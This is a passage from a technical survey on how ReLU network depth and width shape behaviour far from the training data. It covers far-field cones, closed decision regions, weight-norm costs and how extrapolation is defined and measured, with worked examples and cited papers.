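Is this a coincidence that the slightest change would destroy? For the capped diamond it is not. Behind the fifth unit's output are 17 numbers: eight weights and four biases in the first layer, and four weights and one bias in the second. Suppose that each of them changes by at most 0.1. Take an input whose larger coordinate has size m, for instance x₁ = m. The first-layer unit that responds to positive x₁ then outputs at least 0.9m − 0.1m − 0.1, and the fifth unit multiplies this by −0.9 or a more negative number. The other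 three units can only lower the sum further, because their outgoing weights are still negative. So the fifth unit's sum is at most

1.1 − 0.9(0.8m − 0.1) = 1.19 − 0.72m

which is negative for every m above 1.66. The edge of the diamond shifts and bends, but the fifth unit stays off outside a square with corners at (±1.66, ±1.66). The network's output there is constant and equal to its output bias.

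The same reasoning works whenever a second-layer unit's sum, computed without biases, is negative in every direction. The sum stays negative in every direction under small enough weight changes, so the weights that switch the unit off fill a region of weight space with positive volume.

With one hidden layer, a non-constant output can stay bounded only if its growing terms cancel exactly, because each hidden unit is active in one of any two opposite directions. For example, a tent in x₁ used as a class score keeps the confidence bounded because its output weights, 1, −2 and 1, sum to exactly zero. If we change the −2 to −1.99, the score grows as 0.01x₁ to the right of the tent, and against a rival score of 0 the confidence reaches 99.995% by x₁ = 1,000.

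A second hidden layer does not guarantee robustness, either. Wang and Qu's bump is built from tents, which rely on cancellation. If we change one weight in the tent for x₁ from −2 to −1.99, that tent equals 0.01(x₁ − 1) beyond x₁ = 2. At x₁ = 201 it reaches 2, and F is then G(2 + 0 − 1) = 1 for every x₂ outside the interval from 0 to 2. The result is a ridge as high as the original bump, 200 units wide and a hundred units away from it.

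### Depth permits switching off but does not enforce it

Adding a second hidden layer that copies the first doesn't change the function a network computes, because ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z). Deeper networks can therefore produce every endless ridge that a network with one hidden layer can.

A second-layer unit can also grow without limit in every direction, whereas a first-layer unit grows in only half of them. For example, if we reverse the signs in the capped diamond, the fifth unit becomes ReLU(|x₁| + |x₂| − 1), which is off inside the diamond and active everywhere outside it. Depending on its weights, a second-layer unit can therefore be off in every distant direction, active in all of them, or active in only some.

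The output levels off in every direction only if each second-layer unit that affects it turns off or levels off, or if the units that keep growing cancel out. Otherwise, even one unit that keeps growing in some direction makes the output grow there too.

### The cost in weight size

Practical networks can be very wide, and a shallow network with enough units can imitate the capped diamond on any bounded region. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) study how large the weights would have to be.

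They define the penalty on a one-hidden-layer network as half the sum of its squared weights, excluding biases. Weight decay keeps this sum small during training. The same function can have different penalties, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights w and its bias by some λ > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight a by λ leaves the function unchanged but makes the unit's penalty ½(λ²|w|² + a²/λ²). The smallest possible value is |a||w|, the size of the slope change at the unit's crease. The smallest penalty for the tent, for example, is the sum of the slope changes at its three creases, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

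To allow for unlimited width, Ongie and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer that come within ε of a target at every point up to a distance of 1/ε from the origin. They find the smallest sum of squared weights that achieves this and take its limit as ε shrinks to zero. For the capped diamond, the limit is infinite, so shallow networks that approximate it more and more closely over larger and larger regions need weights that grow without limit, however many units they have. The five-unit network with two hidden layers represents the capped diamond exactly, and its squared weights add up to 9 (four for the first layer, four for the second and one for the output).

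Ongie and colleagues proved the same for most piecewise linear functions that are zero outside a bounded set. They conjectured that, with one hidden layer, a continuous piecewise linear function has finite cost only if finitely many units can represent it exactly. McCarty (2023) proved this conjecture in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. The proof uses the fact that a sharp crease requires a nonzero amount of weight on a single hyperplane, because weight spread over many neighbouring hyperplanes only produces smooth bending. Together with the crease argument, McCarty's theorem implies that, with two or more inputs, every nonzero continuous piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded set has infinite cost.

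An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can, however, represent a smooth bump with a finite weight norm. With three inputs, for the function that equals (1 − r²)² at distance r < 1 from the origin and zero beyond, this norm is about 46.3, according to a formula by Ongie and colleagues. Shrinking the bump to radius ε at the same height changes the norm to 46.3/ε. The crease argument does not rule this out, because it assumes finitely many units. An infinitely wide network can spread its weight so thinly that no single crease has a measurable change in slope.

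A real network has finitely many units, so it can only approximate the bump. If 10,000 units equally shared slope changes totalling 46.3 in size, each would contribute about 0.005, and each change would extend to infinity along its crease unless units with the same crease cancelled out. A wide shallow network can therefore be nearly flat over a long range, but never exactly flat in all directions. More inputs also require a smoother bump. For an odd number of inputs n ≥ 3, (1 − r²)ᵏ can be represented with a finite total slope change only if k is at least (n + 1)/2, which is 51 for 101 inputs.

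The capped diamond requires an infinite weight norm only when the network must be accurate over the whole plane. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) compares one and two hidden layers on a bounded set of inputs and at a fixed accuracy. Each input is a pair of unit vectors with d coordinates, and the target is a sawtooth function of their inner product, with more teeth as d grows. Two hidden layers can approximate it with a weight norm that grows polynomially in d, but one hidden layer needs a norm that grows exponentially, even at infinite width.

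The gap also appears in the number of training examples needed. Parkinson and colleagues consider learning methods that trade off training error against weight size. With one hidden layer and fewer than about 2^(Cd) examples, for some constant C, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001, even if someone who knows the true function chooses the best trade-off. With two hidden layers, a number of examples proportional to d¹⁵ is enough to reach any given accuracy. The power of 15 comes from loose bounds, and they expect far fewer would do. They also prove that whatever one hidden layer can learn from a number of examples polynomial in d, two can learn from a number that is also polynomial.

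This is an advantage of depth in learning, not in extrapolation, because all the test inputs come from the same bounded set as the training inputs. The target also oscillates faster as d grows, and the paper acknowledges that such functions may not be typical of those found in practice.

### Does training find the cap?

The costs above are for the best available weights, which gradient descent may not find. Parkinson and colleagues call gradient descent's effect on the gap between depths a major open question.

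In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) come closer to actual training by studying which solutions gradient descent can settle at. Near a minimum where the training error has curvature λ in some direction, a step of size η multiplies the deviation in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, the deviation grows with each step and gradient descent moves away from the minimum, so it cannot settle at sharply curved minima when the steps are large.

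For networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data exactly under squared error, Nacson and colleagues turn this into a limit on the function itself. If we rescale the weights so that each wᵢ has length 1, then

Σ |aᵢ|·gᵢ ≤ 1/η − ½

The factor gᵢ depends on where the crease of unit i lies relative to the training data. With a step size of 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.5. Therefore, at any fixed step size, stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate the capped diamond arbitrarily well, while a network with two hidden layers can represent it as a stable solution.

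The bound only partly restricts the network far from the data. The factor gᵢ is zero if all training points lie on the same side of the crease, so the bound does not restrict creases beyond the data. It does restrict creases that pass through the data, and because each keeps the same slope change all the way to infinity, this restriction also applies far from the data. A stable solution is one that gradient descent stays near after reaching it, so stability does not guarantee that training from random weights will get there.

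A cap may also not improve the fit to the training data. Inside the diamond, the capped and uncapped scores are equal, so if all training points lie there, both networks fit them equally well. As long as the fifth unit is active at every training point, gradient descent also makes exactly the same changes to the shared weights with or without the cap. Whether the output levels off outside the diamond is then a side effect of fitting the points inside it. Only examples outside the diamond, with a target of zero, would distinguish the two networks.

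In classification, even such examples train the network towards high confidence at a distance, not towards a 50% probability. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and it falls whenever the correct class's lead grows. Training points labelled "outside" around the diamond therefore push the scores apart. The capped network can increase both scores, for example to 20h for "inside" and a constant 10 for "outside". It then predicts "outside" with 99.995% confidence at every distance. Its confidence no longer tends to 100%, but the difference would be hard to notice in practice.

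## How does depth shape decision boundaries far from the data?

Far from the training data, the class that a ReLU network predicts depends almost entirely on direction, so the decision regions there are cones, which are sets that contain the whole ray from the origin through each of their points. A second hidden layer allows an arrangement of cones that one hidden layer cannot produce with a score that grows with distance, and each further layer can double the number of cones with a few extra units. Whether a decision region can close before reaching that distance depends on the network's width.

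### From boundaries to cones

A two-class classifier's prediction depends on the sign of f, the score of one class minus the score of the other. Far enough along a ray in direction u, f has the same sign as the far-field function f∞(u) (the output without biases), provided that f∞(u) is not zero, so the prediction stops changing. Since f∞ keeps its sign along each ray from the origin, the inputs where it is positive form cones. In two dimensions, each cone is a sector between two rays.

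Biases can shift a distant boundary sideways without changing its direction. For f(x) = x₂ + 5, the boundary is the line x₂ = −5, while the far-field boundary is x₂ = 0. The angle between them, measured from the origin, is 2.9° at x₁ = 100 and 0.03° at x₁ = 10,000.

Some decision regions cannot be identified from the far-field values f∞. The diamond score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| has a negative far-field value in every direction, so all distant inputs are classified as "outside" and the "inside" region is bounded. If f∞ is zero over a whole range of directions, constants decide the class there. For example, the score T(x₁) − ½, where T is the tent function with its peak at 0, is positive only in the strip between x₁ = −½ and x₁ = ½, which is unbounded but not a cone.

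With a single input, there are only two directions, and depth doesn't affect them. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that a one-input network without biases reduces to W₊·ReLU(x) + W₋·ReLU(−x) at any depth. Depth can therefore affect cones only in networks with at least two inputs.

### The textbook rule about convex regions

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give a common rule about depth and decision boundaries. Without hidden layers, the boundary is a hyperplane. One hidden layer gives the boundary of a convex region, which may be open or closed, and two hidden layers give combinations of convex regions.

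The rule makes sense for threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and it probably originated with networks built from them. With two inputs, each threshold unit in the first layer selects a half-plane. An output unit that requires all the first-layer units to be on selects the intersection of their half-planes, which is convex. With another layer, the network can combine several such intersections.

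But the output unit doesn't have to require all of them, so the rule fails as a limit even for threshold units. Take three linear functions that point in directions 120° apart:

a = x₁

b = −½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂

c = −½x₁ − (√3/2)x₂

A network with one hidden layer can divide the plane into six sectors that alternate between two classes. In one example, the hidden layer has three threshold units, each of which turns on when the input's projection onto one of three directions, spaced 120° apart, is positive. The three projections always sum to zero, so the units are never all on. If the output unit requires at least two of them to be on, the selected region consists of three 60° wedges that meet only at the origin, with three wedges of the other class between them.

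ReLU networks with one hidden layer do not have to produce convex regions either. The score |x₁| − |x₂|, which takes four units, is positive in two opposite wedges. The score

T(x₁) + T(x₁ − 3) + T(x₂) − 1.5

takes nine units and is positive in two separate diamonds, one around (0, 0) and one around (3, 0). The textbook rule describes an easy construction for each depth. The real limit on one hidden layer of ReLU units concerns opposite directions.

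### Why six sectors need a second layer

The far-field function of a network with one hidden layer is a sum f∞(x) = Σ vᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x), where vᵢ is the output weight of unit i. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z,

f∞(x) − f∞(−x) = Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x)

The right-hand side is a linear function of x. Call it L(x).

Now suppose that f∞ alternates between positive and negative over six sectors of 60°. Opposite directions are three sectors apart, so f∞ has opposite signs there. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be vectors of length 1 through the middles of the three positive sectors. Then f∞(uᵢ) is positive and f∞(−uᵢ) is negative, so L(uᵢ) is positive. But the three vectors are 120° apart and sum to zero, so L(u₁) + L(u₂) + L(u₃) = 0 because L is linear. Three positive numbers cannot sum to zero, so f∞ cannot have this sign pattern, however many units the network has.

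Six sectors are not too many for one hidden layer. Eight sectors of 45° are possible, with the score

|x₁| + |x₂| − (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

because a half turn then moves any direction four sectors along, to the same sign. Adding 0.5x₁ to this score merges three of the eight sectors and leaves six of unequal width. What one hidden layer cannot do is give opposite signs to opposite directions in a pattern that no linear function follows.

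*Beyond ReLU* (2025) contains a published version of this result. It splits ReLU(z) into an even part, ½|z|, and an odd part, ½z, and concludes that the odd part of a bias-free network with one hidden layer is linear. This explains why Bietti and Mairal (2019) found that the kernel of such a network, the similarity function that describes how it learns at infinite width, has zero strength at every odd frequency above 1. On a circle, frequency 3 is the wave cos 3θ, whose sign alternates over six sectors.

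The proof assumes that f∞ is not zero in the directions concerned. If it is zero, one hidden layer can imitate threshold units. The soft step

s(z) = ReLU(z + ½) − ReLU(z − ½) − ½

equals −½ below z = −½ and ½ above z = ½. Away from the boundaries, s(a) + s(b) + s(c) is therefore ½ where at least two of a, b and c are positive and −½ elsewhere. Six units in one hidden layer reproduce the six sectors at any distance, with a score that never grows.

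Like the tent function, this construction depends on exact cancellation. If the weight of the second ReLU in s(a) changes from −1 to −0.99, the prediction along the positive x₁-axis flips at a distance of 50.5.

Two hidden layers can do the same with a score that grows in proportion to distance:

F(x) = −max(a, b, c) − min(a, b, c)

Because a, b and c sum to zero, F is the middle of the three values. It is positive where two of them are positive and negative where two are negative.

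| Direction | a | b | c | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| 60° | ½ | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| 120° | −½ | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 180° | −1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 240° | −½ | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| 300° | ½ | −1 | ½ | ½ |

To build F, let M = ReLU(b − a). Then max(a, b) = a + M and min(a, b) = b − M, and a second layer brings in c:

F = −2c − ReLU(a − c + M) + ReLU(c − b + M)

The first hidden layer needs five units, one for M and four to pass on x₁ and x₂ as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The second needs four, two for the terms above and two to pass on c. At distance r, the score in the middle of each sector is r/2 or −r/2. A small relative change in the weights changes this score by a small percentage, so the prediction there stays the same at every distance. The edges of the sectors tilt only slightly.

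By Arora and colleagues' bound, no pattern of sectors in the plane needs a third hidden layer.

The same limit applies to N-bit parity, a classic test problem with more inputs. The task is to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that a single hidden layer of N ReLU units can compute parity when each bit is coded as 1 or −1. With three bits, the inputs are the corners of a cube, the parity is given by the sign of x₁x₂x₃, and opposite corners have opposite parity. The corners (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) all have a positive product and sum to zero, so by the argument about L, the far-field sign cannot be correct at all eight corners. A one-hidden-layer network can classify every corner of the original cube correctly, but as we enlarge the cube, the score cannot keep growing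 with the correct sign at every corner.

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) proves that a class of bias-free networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate every continuous function. In its experiments, however, these networks classified standard image datasets about as well as similar networks with biases, possibly because real classes rarely require opposite answers in opposite directions.

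### How depth multiplies cones

In the far field of a two-input network with one hidden layer of N units, the creases form at most N lines through the origin, which cut the plane into at most 2N sectors. In each sector, f∞ is linear and, if N is at least 2, changes sign at most once. So N units can give at most 2N sectors on which the sign of f∞ alternates.

Additional layers can do this with far fewer units by folding the plane. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) lays the four quadrants on top of each other. If we rotate the folded quadrant by −45°, half of it lies above the horizontal axis and half below, and another absolute value folds the two halves together. The plane is now a stack of eight wedges, and each further rotation and fold doubles the number of wedges. A linear score that changes sign in the middle of the final folded wedge changes sign once in each wedge of the original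 plane.

Each fold takes one hidden layer, which has four units for the first fold and three for each later one. Ten hidden layers with 31 units in total therefore produce 2,048 alternating sectors, while a single hidden layer needs at least 1,024 units to produce the same number.

The folding network needs precisely chosen weights, and the construction gives no reason to think gradient descent would find them. The construction shows how many cones a deep network can have, but a deep network can also have just two.

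### Width and closed regions

A network with one hidden layer can enclose a class in a bounded region if the layer is wide enough, as the diamond shows, but a network whose layers are all too narrow cannot do so at any depth. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that if no layer has more units than the network has inputs, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. The theorem covers ReLU and all continuous, strictly monotonic activation functions.

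If the first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, some direction is at right angles to all the weight vectors in that layer, so moving the input along it does not change any unit's activation. The case where every hidden layer has exactly n units for n inputs is harder.

The proof starts from the last hidden layer, where a class occupies a set bounded by flat walls, one for each rival class. Enclosing a point in n dimensions takes at least n + 1 walls, and there are fewer than that, so the set is unbounded. The proof then traces this set back to the inputs. To do this, Beise and colleagues first show that a tiny change makes every weight matrix invertible without adding anything to the decision region, so they can assume the matrices are invertible.

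If every unit is active throughout a connected piece of the region, the hidden layers act on that piece as a single invertible affine map. Such a map keeps unbounded sets unbounded, so the piece is unbounded too. Otherwise, some unit is off at some point x₀ in the piece, and we can pick this unit from the earliest layer where that happens. Lowering only this unit's weighted sum leaves its output at zero, so the prediction doesn't change. All earlier layers are affine and invertible on the piece, so there is a straight path from x₀ that lowers this sum without changing the others in its layer. The prediction stays the same along this path, so the path runs to infinity without leaving the piece.

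Beise and colleagues count the output layer when they measure width, so the number of classes also matters. With two inputs and four classes, a network can enclose a region without any hidden layer. If the class scores are 1, 2a, 2b and 2c, the network predicts the first class inside the triangle where a, b and c are all below ½. This needs three other classes, one for each side of the triangle.

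One extra unit removes the restriction for two classes. With two inputs, the score

1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(c)

is positive only in a hexagon around the origin. Three units in one hidden layer can therefore surround a class, while a hundred hidden layers of two units each cannot. It follows that narrow networks are not universal approximators, even on a bounded set of inputs. If a function is −1 at the centre of a square and 1 all along its edge, a network of width two cannot stay within ½ of it everywhere, because its negative region would have to reach the edge.

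### What the width limit does to trained networks

Beise and colleagues tested the theorem on two spheres centered at the origin, one for each class, with the outer sphere twice as large as the inner one. They trained networks with 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs and 1, 2 or 10 layers, where each layer had either as many units as there were inputs or one more. The training set had ten million points per sphere, and they repeated each of the 24 combinations 100 times. This is one of the few experiments that vary depth while controlling width.

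No network with n inputs and n units per layer classified all test points correctly, at any depth. Pictures of the networks with two and three inputs show the region assigned to the inner class extending out through the outer class, even before training. An extra unit per layer makes a correct solution possible, and some networks with n + 1 units reached it, but with 8 and 20 inputs some combinations never did in 100 attempts.

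The limit had no visible effect on image classification. Beise and colleagues trained networks with two to five hidden layers on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, clothing and handwritten letters. Widths far below 784 were enough to classify every training image correctly. In such a network, every decision region extends forever in at least one direction that the first layer ignores. This doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the region doesn't run into images of another class, which is easy to avoid in 784 dimensions. Beise and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions in which images actually vary might be the more relevant threshold, but leave this open.

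### How many pieces a class can have

A class's decision region can be unbounded and still consist of several pieces, but Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein proved in 2018 that it is a single connected region in some narrow networks. Le and Phung (2019) restate the conditions in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?*: no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the inputs, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Ordinary ReLU doesn't meet the activation condition because it sets negative values to zero, but leaky ReLU does because it multiplies them by a small positive factor instead.

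Depth affects decision boundaries far from the data in ReLU networks with two inputs and two units per layer. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (Vallin, Larsson and Larson, 2023) describes every decision boundary that one hidden layer of d units can produce with d inputs. Apart from special cases, the boundary has 2ᵈ − 2ᵐ flat pieces, where m is a whole number that depends on the weights, and there are only d different shapes up to stretching, tilting and shifting. With two inputs, the boundary is a bent line with two or three straight pieces that divides the plane into two connected regions.

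An example by Beise and colleagues shows how such a boundary can look different from close up. In simplified form, its score is

½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) − ¼

Within the square where both inputs are between −1 and 1, the negative class occupies two separate regions, in the corners on the left. These regions join outside the square, to the left of the point (−1.25, −0.25), so counting negative regions only within the square gives one too many.

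With a second hidden layer, the separation can be real. Let y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂) be the outputs of the first layer, and let the score be

½·ReLU(y₂ − y₁ + 2) − 2·ReLU(1 − y₁ − y₂) − ¼

This is another example from the same paper, with the sign of the last bias corrected. Along the x₁-axis, the score is negative up to about x₁ = 0.83, positive from there to 1.5, and negative beyond 1.5. The two negative intervals lie in separate regions of the plane, and both regions are unbounded, as the width theorem requires.

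In *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey use topology to prove that the decision boundary itself is also either empty or unbounded for networks with one output, at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input. Their new result is that a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n + 1 units, the smallest width at which bounded pieces are possible, can have at most one bounded piece per class, except at special values of the decision threshold.

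This follows from the small number of creases. Within a bounded piece of the positive class, the score reaches its maximum at a vertex, a point where n creases cross. With only n + 1 creases, any two vertices share at least n − 1 of them, so a straight edge joins the two vertices, and the score is affine along it. If there were two bounded pieces, the score would be above the threshold at both ends of such an edge and therefore all along it, so the edge would connect the pieces into one. The same argument works for the negative class, with minima in place of maxima.

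This limit disappears with more units, even in one hidden layer, as the two diamonds with nine units show. In these results, extra width permits more islands, while depth lets a network too narrow to form any island divide a class into several unbounded pieces.

### Unbounded linear regions

Linear regions are smaller building blocks than decision regions, and they can also be bounded or unbounded. Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test that works at any depth. Each unit, whatever its layer, contributes one inequality to the linear region around a given input. We can write the region as the set of x with Wx ≤ v, where W has one row per unit. The region is bounded if and only if both of these conditions hold:

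- No nonzero direction is at right angles to every row of W.
- Some combination of the rows, with all coefficients at least 1, sums to zero.

Together, the conditions mean that moving far enough in any direction crosses a wall. For the triangle where a, b and c are at most ½, the three rows point 120° apart and add up to zero when each has a coefficient of 1. A standard linear programming solver can check the second condition.

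If a network has fewer units in total than inputs, the first condition always fails and every linear region is unbounded. For example, with 784 inputs and 700 units, every region is unbounded whether the units form one layer or ten.

Ponomarchuk and colleagues measured running time on random networks of different sizes. In one series of experiments, they fixed the number of inputs at 1,024 and varied the number of units. Running time jumped at 1,024 units, because with fewer units the answer is known without solving a linear program. They did not count the unbounded regions, so their experiments don't show how the share of unbounded regions changes with depth.

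### Boundaries just outside the data

Yousefzadeh studied how trained decision boundaries continue at moderate distances from the training points, within a bounded plane around them. He starts with a degree-7 polynomial that separates two classes. Many other curves separate the same points equally well, but changing the polynomial's path outside the data while keeping its shape inside requires a higher degree. He argues that neural networks need spare parameters for the same reason, along with a suitable training method.

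He then trained ReLU networks that he calls "2-layer", which usually means one hidden layer, on two classes in the plane. Networks with 2, 5 and 10 units could not separate the classes. Thirty units were just enough. Three training procedures produced three 30-unit networks whose boundaries differed slightly among the training points and also differed outside them. With 50, 100 and 200 units, the number of separate boundaries grew inside and outside the region the training points span.

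The growth fits the bound of 2N sectors for N units, or 400 for 200 units, although a plot of a bounded area may not show the final cones. The evidence is a few plotted networks, with no measure of how often the extended boundaries were right. Yousefzadeh varied the number of units and the training procedure but not the number of layers, so the experiment supports his point about spare parameters but doesn't compare depths.

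## How is extrapolation measured?

Papers on extrapolation disagree about which inputs count as outside the training data, and the same network can look much better under one error measure than another. Researchers comparing depths have to choose a definition and an error measure first, or they may mistake a quirk of the measure for an effect of the added layers.

### Three definitions of "outside"

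Xu and colleagues define extrapolation through the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Any input outside the support counts as extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the convex hull of the training points instead. The hull contains every weighted average of the points, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. For points in the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A third definition counts an input as extrapolation if its nearest training point is further away than some threshold.

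Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, remark that the first two definitions are not completely compatible. A training set of 1,000 random points on a circle of radius 1 shows how far apart all three can be:

| Input | Outside the support? | Outside the hull? | More than 0.5 from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new random point on the circle | no | yes | no |
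| The centre (0, 0) | yes | no | yes |
| (1.1, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| (10, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

The new point on the circle is outside the hull because the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. The results in the distance column depend on the threshold and on the units of each input, since switching one input from metres to centimetres can change which training point is nearest. Rescaling inputs this way never changes whether a point is inside the hull.

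The definitions agree for inputs far enough from the training data. If all training data lie within a distance R of the origin, a point at distance 10R from the origin is outside both their support and their convex hull, and at least 9R from every training point. The choice of definition therefore matters most for inputs near the data, such as ordinary test images.

### Testing hull membership

To test whether x is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ, we look for weights α₁, …, αₙ with

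αᵢ ≥ 0, Σ αᵢ = 1 and Σ αᵢxᵢ = x

These conditions are all linear, so a linear programming solver can either find such weights or prove that none exist. If none exist, there is a direction w in which x lies beyond all the training points, so that w·x > w·xᵢ for every i. Yousefzadeh describes the test as a search for a hyperplane that separates x from the training set.

If the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (0.3, 0.3) is in their hull, with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The point (0.6, 0.6) is outside because it would need a negative weight (−0.2, 0.6 and 0.6). The direction w = (1, 1) separates it from the hull, since w·x is 1.2 there and at most 1 on the training points. To find the distance to the hull, Yousefzadeh minimises |x − Σ αᵢxᵢ|² under the same conditions on the weights. For (0.6, 0.6), the nearest hull point is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of about 0.14.

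### Why nearly all test images are outside the hull

Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. The distances are moderate: the CIFAR-10 test image furthest from the hull is about 3,500 away in pixel space, while two training images are 4,838 apart on average and at most 13,621.

In high dimensions, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the convex hull of the training data. If every coordinate of every point is an independent standard normal number, a new point x in 100 dimensions has a length of about √100 = 10. We can choose the direction of x as the separating direction w. Along w, x lies at 10, while each training point's position is a single standard normal number. The largest of a million such numbers is typically about 5, so with a million training points, a hyperplane between 5 and 10 separates x from all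 of them. The point x can be in the hull only if no direction separates it, and it would take roughly 10²³ training points to expect even one beyond x in this direction.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used the hull definition before Balestriero and colleagues did. It gives a related reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body is near its boundary. In a 784-dimensional ball, for example, 99.96% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius.

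Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi on points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and outside it if there are fewer. For d = 100, this threshold is about 10¹³, which is far too low. Half of the points in such a ball lie beyond 99.3% of its radius, and the part of the ball even further out in the direction of such a point holds less than 10⁻⁹⁰ of the volume. The threshold seems to apply instead to whether any training point lies in the hull of the others. Correcting this strengthens their conclusion, because even more points are required.

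They also tested images after a pretrained ResNet18 had turned them into 512 features. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull when they kept only 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen features:

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Dropping features can move points into the hull but never out of it, because a weighted average of training points is still one after we delete coordinates. The percentages of points inside the hull would therefore be the same or lower with all 512 features.

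The number of training points needed for interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, not on how many ways the data can vary. This matters for images, which vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues show this with synthetic data on a curve. One number is enough to locate a point on the curve, but the number of training points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through.

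### What the critics conclude

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the hull-based definition but disputes the space in which it is applied. Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 outputs of their last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull, so by the same definition the classifiers were interpolating.

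Compression can create this result, however. Balestriero and colleagues tested eight popular methods for drawing the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but all eight methods made the points look like interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot checked that accuracy survives compression, which shows that the coordinates keep the information about classes but does not guarantee that they keep the geometry. Yousefzadeh also looked for such a space inside a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found that all test images were outside the hull even in the network's 64-dimensional last layer. *Over-parameterization* (2022), a later paper in the same line of work, calls the extent of this extrapolation significant but limited.

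Bonnasse-Gahot's second result is more useful for measuring extrapolation. When images were compressed to 16 coordinates, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training image as a predictor of correct classification. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly, were an exception for some distance measures. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of accuracy, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call ordinary image classification extrapolation.

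Definitions based on hidden layers also make it hard to compare depths, because each network has its own hidden layers and the same test image could count as interpolation for one depth and extrapolation for another. A fair comparison needs a boundary in input space. Far from the training data, the simplest boundary is a fixed distance from the centre of the data, measured in multiples of R.

### Measuring errors

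Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error as the expected loss on inputs drawn from a distribution outside the training support. The result depends heavily on that distribution. For example, the one-input network from the first section, with c = 0, outputs 3x − 2 outside the training range, while its target is x². Its mean absolute error is 25 on inputs spread evenly between 2 and 10, and 3,250 on inputs spread evenly between 2 and 100. Averaging over several directions can also hide that the network is accurate in one direction and fails in another.

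The definition requires the test region to exclude the training region. In the experiments as Xu and colleagues describe them, though, test inputs come from a larger cube that includes the training cube. If a network has one input and is trained between −1 and 1 and tested between −2 and 2, half of the test points are inside the training range. With eight inputs and the same ranges, only 0.4% are.

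Because their test ranges differ in size, Xu and colleagues also report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the size of the true value. MAPE becomes very large when the true value is close to zero. For example, predicting 1 where the truth is 0.01 is an error of 9,900%. For a target like x², MAPE also barely distinguishes between networks far from the training data, because the error of every straight line tends to 100% as x grows. At x = 1,000, the network that continues with slope 3 has an error of 99.7%, and the version with c = 5, which continues with slope 8, has an error of 99.2%.

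In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) divide the mean absolute error by the mean size of the true values, so a single true value near zero doesn't inflate the result. A network that always outputs zero scores 100% on this measure. They trained networks with five hidden layers of tanh units on sin x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. With x as the input, the networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it, which is worse than always outputting zero. The error was 0.3% in both ranges when the inputs were sin x and cos x instead.

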